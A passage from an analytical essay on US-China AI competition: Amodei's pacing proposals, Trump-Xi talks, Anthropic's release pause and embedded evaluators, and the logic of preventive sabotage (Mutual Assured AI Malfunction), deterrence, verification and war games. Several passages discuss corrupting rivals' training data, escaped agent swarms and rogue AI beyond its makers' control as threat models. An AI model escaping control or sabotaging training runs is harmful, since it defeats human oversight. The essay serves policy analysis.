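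There is better evidence that dropping the demand would not have won Beijing over. The controls were already American law and would have stayed in force even if the essay had not mentioned them. The foreign ministry complained about the talk of danger in general, and the commerce ministry had made its accusation of hegemony before the essay was written. George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Fortune that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and does not need American permission to go faster or slower.

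Dropping the chip demand would also have weakened Amodei's support at home, where opponents were already calling the plan a gift to China. He was addressing both Americans who would accept a slowdown only if China stayed behind and Chinese readers who would reject one on those terms, and each group could read what he told the other.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. The White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with a first follow-up in November. It also said the two countries would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Xi's published opening remarks were more general. He said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

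The American record of the meeting mostly lists procedures, while the Chinese record states a principle, and neither committed anyone to a slower pace. The essay can't be credited with bringing about the talks, because the Chinese commerce ministry said on 9 September that the two presidents had already agreed to hold them. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action was very difficult because both had also declared AI valuable in global competition.

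The hotline may turn out to be the most useful result. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese servers, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether the attack was deliberate. A quick explanation from Washington could help if Beijing had some reason to believe it.

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November limited remote access to chips, as Amodei had asked in September, though officials may well have planned it without him. Where the idea came from hardly matters to a Chinese analyst. Two months after an American executive proposed combining pacing with containment, Washington had tightened containment but the president had ruled out pacing.

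Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. The Chinese commerce ministry had accused Washington of departing from the consensus the two leaders reached in September, so the two governments no longer agreed about what that consensus meant. Trump then spoke of "joint guardrails", though he had written two months earlier that a strong president was guardrail enough. He thereby at least conceded that a rule might bind both countries. But he gave up nothing by saying so, whereas the chip rule reduces American companies' sales, so Beijing has good reason to give the rule more weight.

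### What Anthropic did

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November. By then outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, as he had promised, and the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei now proposed a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over all the work of improving itself, and it would pace development at the frontier. Anthropic was voluntarily taking several other measures, which he described as first steps towards following such a law. On the same day the company paused the general release of new advanced models, and four days later it published figures on the progress of models it had never released.

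Amodei still refused to stop. In his second essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies could make it safe. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the second point more than he argues for it. A week later Amodei seemed more open to a pause. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support one as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is the position of a player in a coordination game who wants proof that the other side is holding back.

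Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the United States should move first by pausing AI research and development immediately, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiating. He thinks a domestic slowdown can't be enough because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slow development, far longer than America's lead over China. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

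In the invented example above, a six-month American pause would cut the lead from 20 points to 10. A government set on winning would be unwilling to give up that much, so the pause might convince Beijing that Washington is not set on winning. The pause would also be risky, because the United States would have a smaller lead if the talks failed. Amodei's condition avoids that risk, but it gives China no new evidence about American intentions until the two countries have solved the problem of verification.

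### Which signals were costly

The chip demand required less sacrifice from Anthropic than any other part of Amodei's plan, because Anthropic doesn't sell chips and competes with the Chinese companies that need them. The demand reflects his views on China, but a company that cared only about its market share might have made it too. Altman, Musk and Hassabis also gave up little with their endorsements, though these may have carried some financial risk. An Associated Press headline that Monday reported AI stocks plunging after the calls to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to list their shares. Investors evidently thought there was some chance that the companies meant it.

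Anthropic gave up more by accepting embedded evaluators, because they are outsiders who see company secrets and make it harder for the company to break its promises quietly. A company planning to race in secret would find them very inconvenient. A company planning to race openly could put up with them, since their job is to check and report, and Anthropic has not given them the power to stop a training run.

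The release pause probably costs Anthropic the most money, since it can't sell what it doesn't release. But it is harder to interpret as evidence of restraint. If AI has become good enough to speed up AI research, a company that wanted to race as fast as possible might also keep its best model for its own researchers. The scores Anthropic published for its unreleased models show that its internal progress continued after September. This is consistent with Amodei's promise, which never included halting progress, but a sceptical rival could conclude from the same scores that Anthropic had not slowed down. Publishing them counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company using the pause to hide rapid development would have preferred to keep them private.

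Other American companies are the most likely to respond to these signals. OpenAI disclosed figures on one of its unreleased models shortly before Anthropic did, a small example of one company's openness following another's proposal. No Chinese company or ministry is known to have slowed development in response. Beijing is mainly trying to work out what the American government wants, and Anthropic can't make promises on that government's behalf. Washington's costly signals that autumn pointed towards denying China chips.

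A reversal could leave the companies worse off than if Amodei had never made the offer. Suppose Anthropic ended its pause by releasing something like the best model it had in house in November. Its public score on the capability index would jump by about 7 points, more than its released models had gained between August and November. A competitor that had seen the pause as restraint, and had perhaps delayed its own model, could easily conclude that Anthropic had used the time to get further ahead. OpenAI's rules already allow it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Chinese critics who had called the essay a trick would say they had been right, and the next American executive to propose a slowdown would find it harder to persuade anyone, even if the danger had become much clearer by then.

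Anthropic could reduce this risk by announcing in advance what would end the pause. If it named the safety tests a model must pass, and the evaluators confirmed the results, its rivals could tell a planned release from a broken promise. It especially needs to do this because in February it gave up an earlier promise to pause.

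## When a rival seems close to success: war games and plans for sabotage or restraint

Early in a race, a government that believes it is behind can spend more and work faster. If it decides late in the race that its rival is months away from superintelligence, it no longer has time to catch up. It must either accept the rival's success or take preventive action, which means using an attack or sabotage to stop the rival from gaining the capability. A change of belief is therefore most dangerous near the end, when a mistake could start a war.

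### When an attack seems worthwhile

A state that starts a weapons programme pays for it immediately but becomes stronger only later, so for a time a rival could still stop the programme by attacking. Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that peace holds if rivals are certain to notice the programme, because the threat of attack deters the state from starting it. If the programme might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret. A rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

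In a simplified version of this reasoning, an attack pays if

p × s × L > C,

where p is the chance that the rival really has a programme that will succeed unless someone stops it, s is the chance that the attack works, L is the loss the attacker would suffer from the rival's success, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The table uses invented numbers to show how large p must be.

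| Attack | Cost (C) | Chance it works (s) | Needed p if L = 50 | Needed p if L = 100 | Needed p if L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cyberattack | 2 | 50% | 8% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Missile strike on data centres | 60 | 90% | Never worthwhile | 67% | 22% |

When L is 100, a government that thinks a rival's project has a 10% chance of being dangerous already has reason to sabotage it. If that estimate is accurate, nine out of ten such attacks will hit projects that did not pose that danger. Beliefs about what superintelligence could do matter as much as beliefs about the rival. An official whose new view of superintelligence raises L from 100 to 300 may want a missile strike on evidence he found far too weak the day before.

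Now suppose the rival's networks are too secure for a cyberattack, and the government is 80% sure the rival will succeed. With L at 100, the government expects to lose 80 if it does nothing and 68 if it launches missiles. If it had years to spare, it could instead spend 10 on a crash programme that cut the rival's chance of winning to 40%. Its total expected loss would then be 50, so it would have no reason to strike. If it had only months left, the crash programme would achieve nothing, and the strike would give the lowest expected loss.

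### Iraq in 2003

According to *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 mainly to stop a suspected nuclear weapons programme. Washington expected an Iraqi bomb to protect Saddam Hussein from any attempt to remove him. It also expected to win a war fairly easily, because it had done so in 1991. Because of the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the administration no longer trusted its intelligence agencies to notice threats in time, and it feared that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists.

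Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly believed that the government should treat a very unlikely but disastrous threat as if it were certain, a view known as the "one percent doctrine". Under the formula above, attacking on a 1% chance makes sense only if the disaster would be at least a hundred times as bad as the attack, and more than that if the attack might fail.

In September 2002, Saddam agreed to let United Nations inspectors into Iraq for the first time in nearly four years. Their findings were ambiguous, and Washington wanted conclusive proof that Iraq had disarmed. After the invasion, it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to build them. Saddam had refused to admit that his nuclear programme was gone, perhaps because he wanted Iran, Israel and his opponents at home to remain unsure. Khrushchev had also kept others uncertain about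 his missiles, until the tactic backfired.

Debs and Monteiro consider the invasion a mistake that a rational government could have made with the information it had. The political scientist David Lake blames self-delusion, because American leaders ignored evidence that the programmes had ended and did not get the best available information about what a war would cost. Debs and Monteiro concede that their theory can't explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. This is a large gap, since L affects the decision as much as p does. The administration also badly misjudged C, as American troops did not leave until 2011.

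The same theory explains why the United States did not attack North Korea, which really was building a bomb. North Korea could have bombarded American allies with conventional weapons, so a war would have done far more harm. China has nuclear weapons as well as conventional ones, so an open attack on its AI projects would be even less worthwhile. But the threat of retaliation is less effective at deterring secret sabotage, because an attacker can hope to deny it.

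### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. The rivals would act because they might be dominated if the project succeeded, or destroyed if its makers lost control of the AI.

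The attacks would escalate in steps, starting with spying to find out what a rival is doing. Hackers or bribed insiders may then secretly corrupt the training data or damage a model, so that an expensive training run produces something mediocre. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on power plants and cooling systems, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

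Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the great powers' situation, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. A spy can watch most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in their office chat software or their employees' phones. Nobody can defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. States have also sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work during the Second World War and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes.

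IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes the claim that MAIM is the default from the claim that it is desirable. The first claim requires that China be willing to sabotage an American project rather than be disempowered, and that the United States then back down rather than risk a world war. If China has a 70% chance of acting, and the United States then has a 70% chance of backing down, the threat stops the project only 49% of the time. Someone could doubt that MAIM is the default and still want governments to make it more likely.

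### Seeing the bid and agreeing on the line

A threat of sabotage deters a secret project only if the rival is likely to find it. Suppose the project costs 10 and would bring a gain of 40, but an attack would wipe out the gain and do another 20 in damage. The project is then worth starting if the chance of detection is below 50%. False alarms make deterrence harder because they reduce the benefit of holding back. If a country that holds back still has a 30% chance of being attacked by mistake, the chance of detecting a real project has to exceed 60% to deter it.

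*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that stability depends on each side being able to see the other's work and sabotage it. Satellites can spot a data centre but can't measure the models inside it. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's private data, could not be sure whether the company had reached its threshold for automated research.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections, since a state that opens its data centres is less likely to lose them to a mistaken attack. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was creating a dangerous new model, without revealing any secrets. This would solve much of the problem if both governments trusted the inspector, but they would first have to agree on what it should look for.

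Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research. Companies are approaching it gradually, as AI takes over one research task after another. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that there is no obvious moment to attack. A vague threshold can still deter a cautious state, which may stay well away from it. It is less useful against a company that crosses the threshold during ordinary work without believing it has done anything provocative.

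Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a treaty would expose both military and commercial secrets to inspectors. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. Such markers would help a rival avoid bombing civilian systems, but a civilian laboratory could still build superintelligence.

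### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

For deterrence to work, everyone must know that they will be sabotaged if they cross the line. But covert sabotage works best when the victim doesn't notice it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help hackers hide their work. This unpredictability could also lead a company to blame a foreign government for an ordinary failure. The company's own government might then retaliate for an attack that never happened.

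Karl Mueller, also writing in the 2025 volume, expects threats of retaliation to do little to deter attacks that a state can deny. A country that can't prove who damaged its model may hesitate to punish anyone. That makes sabotage less risky for the attacker and more tempting even on thin evidence.

Better security at AI projects could make deterrence more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing, but they warn that projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. States could then stop a rival only by threatening missile strikes. Yet companies also need better security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models.

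Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to limit escalation. States could explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, prepare better cyberattacks so that they would not need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They could also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that might have made a nuclear first strike seem survivable. Hendrycks and colleagues see the resulting standoff as a temporary arrangement that gives states time to work out verification.

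The critics doubt that it would gain much time. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) predicts a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side almost paranoid about the other. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. That objection is weaker if superintelligence requires a few enormous data centres, since an attacker might need to hit only those.

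The threat could also make a leader hurry. Mazarr notes that a project might be able to prevent a strike by its rivals if it reaches superintelligence first. Its makers would therefore want to finish quickly and hide their progress. An essay published by the Lowy Institute predicts that fear of losing will push both Washington and Beijing to launch unfinished and unsafe systems. Like Tan's model of deployment, the essay assumes that the rival won't stop.

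### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He doesn't expect either country to trust the promise very much, so under his plan, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and protect itself against attacks that use AI. Protection is the most important part of the plan and would include better cybersecurity, hardened power and water systems, and AI infrastructure spread over many sites, some of them hidden.

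Mazarr thinks MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the nuclear peace. Each superpower was safe because it could retaliate after a first strike, which made striking first pointless. Under MAIM, by contrast, states stay ready to strike first. A country that could absorb an AI-enabled attack and retaliate would have less reason to attack a rival's laboratory, because the rival's success would no longer be fatal. In the table, reducing the loss from 100 to 50 makes a missile strike pointless no matter how certain the government is.

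The argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single advance would give one country complete dominance. He concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might still act on that belief. Gradual progress also has a danger: a country might find no single step worth fighting over and still end up far behind. The acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026 counts against Mazarr's forecast.

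*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers a similar plan. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave American leaders as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. These preparations would be useful even if Washington had completely misread Beijing, a quality Jervis looked for in any policy towards a rival.

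James Fearon gives the best reason to think a country could survive a rival's success. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with AGI could not be confident of destroying all of a great power's nuclear weapons at once. The attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off computer networks. A country with a secure nuclear force would therefore remain an independent power even if it lost the race. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological weapons.

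Neither Rideout nor a secure nuclear force would protect a country from an AI that had escaped its makers' control. MAIM's strongest advantage over the alternatives is that it is meant to stop a rival's reckless project as well as a successful one. Resilience might limit the damage from a weak rogue system, but probably not from one far more capable than its human opponents.

Hiding data centres could also make it harder to reassure a rival. Mazarr wants to conceal some of them so that nobody can destroy the American AI industry in a single strike. A Chinese analyst who found a hidden data centre would have trouble telling a backup site from a secret bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could frighten a rival.

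### Whether faster development would be safer

Kreps would reduce the danger by shortening the period in which states have to guess. She argues that uncertainty causes more miscalculation than capability does, and that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. She compares this period to the years between 1945 and 1962, when American and Soviet leaders went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while knowing little about each other's intentions.

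Kreps thinks governments could use AGI, once it existed, to understand each other better. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look from the other side and warn leaders where a crisis might escalate. In her view, rivals would run their own simulations rather than share one system, but they would test them with common methods so that their forecasts might at least partly agree.

Her argument relies on risk accumulating over time. If there were a 0.5% chance each month that a false alarm would start a war, the chance would be 26% over five years but only 11% over two. If hurrying raised the monthly chance to 1.25%, the shorter period would have no benefit, because the chance over two years would also be 26%.

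Miles Brundage thinks hurrying does raise the risk. He observes in the same volume that companies once held new models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that more experienced safety teams explain some of the change but blames competition for part of it. A government racing to finish first would also have less reason to show its rival what it was doing.

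Kreps assumes that governments could see roughly how large each other's training runs were and how well the resulting models performed. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' energy use. She admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress loses out to one that doesn't. Much of the benefit she expects comes from openness rather than speed, and states could be just as open while developing AI slowly.

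### What war games have found

No one has experienced the last months of a race to superintelligence, so researchers use role-play to study them. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, participants play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators ran 43 games over four years and looked for recurring patterns. They found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Participants also struggled to reconcile the interests of companies with those of their governments.

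RAND's exercises last about two hours and begin with a crisis. According to Girven, who works on them, RAND had run 52 sessions by late 2025, each using one of nine scenarios and together totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is roughly 13 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, Two Moonshots, in which players advised a simulated national security adviser. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage urged a more aggressive response. Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left. These are the beliefs that make preventive action attractive in the formula, and both are about the technology, so two advisers who agreed about China's intentions could still disagree about whether to confront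 it.

A game can reveal a danger that its designers overlooked, but it can't show how often that danger would arise in real life. The designers choose the crisis, and the people running the game usually decide what happens after each move. Players know that nobody will die if they make a mistake, and a two-hour game leaves little time for the private messages and second thoughts that might calm a real crisis. Players may also guess the rival's aims from how the scenario is written.

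Running only a few games makes the problem worse. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players formed a simulated committee of the National Security Council. If each group in such an exercise were only 50% likely to escalate, all four would still do so one time in sixteen, so even a unanimous result could be chance. Running the game hundreds of times would fix the sample size but wouldn't make the scenario more realistic.

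CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years of experience in national security. The games randomly varied how much each group knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its military and security agencies, and kept everything else the same to isolate the effect. The differences in AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategies. That is some evidence against the idea that uncertainty about a rival's AI makes leaders reckless, but the games concerned the military AI of 2023, and no player had reason to think that the rival was about to win for good.
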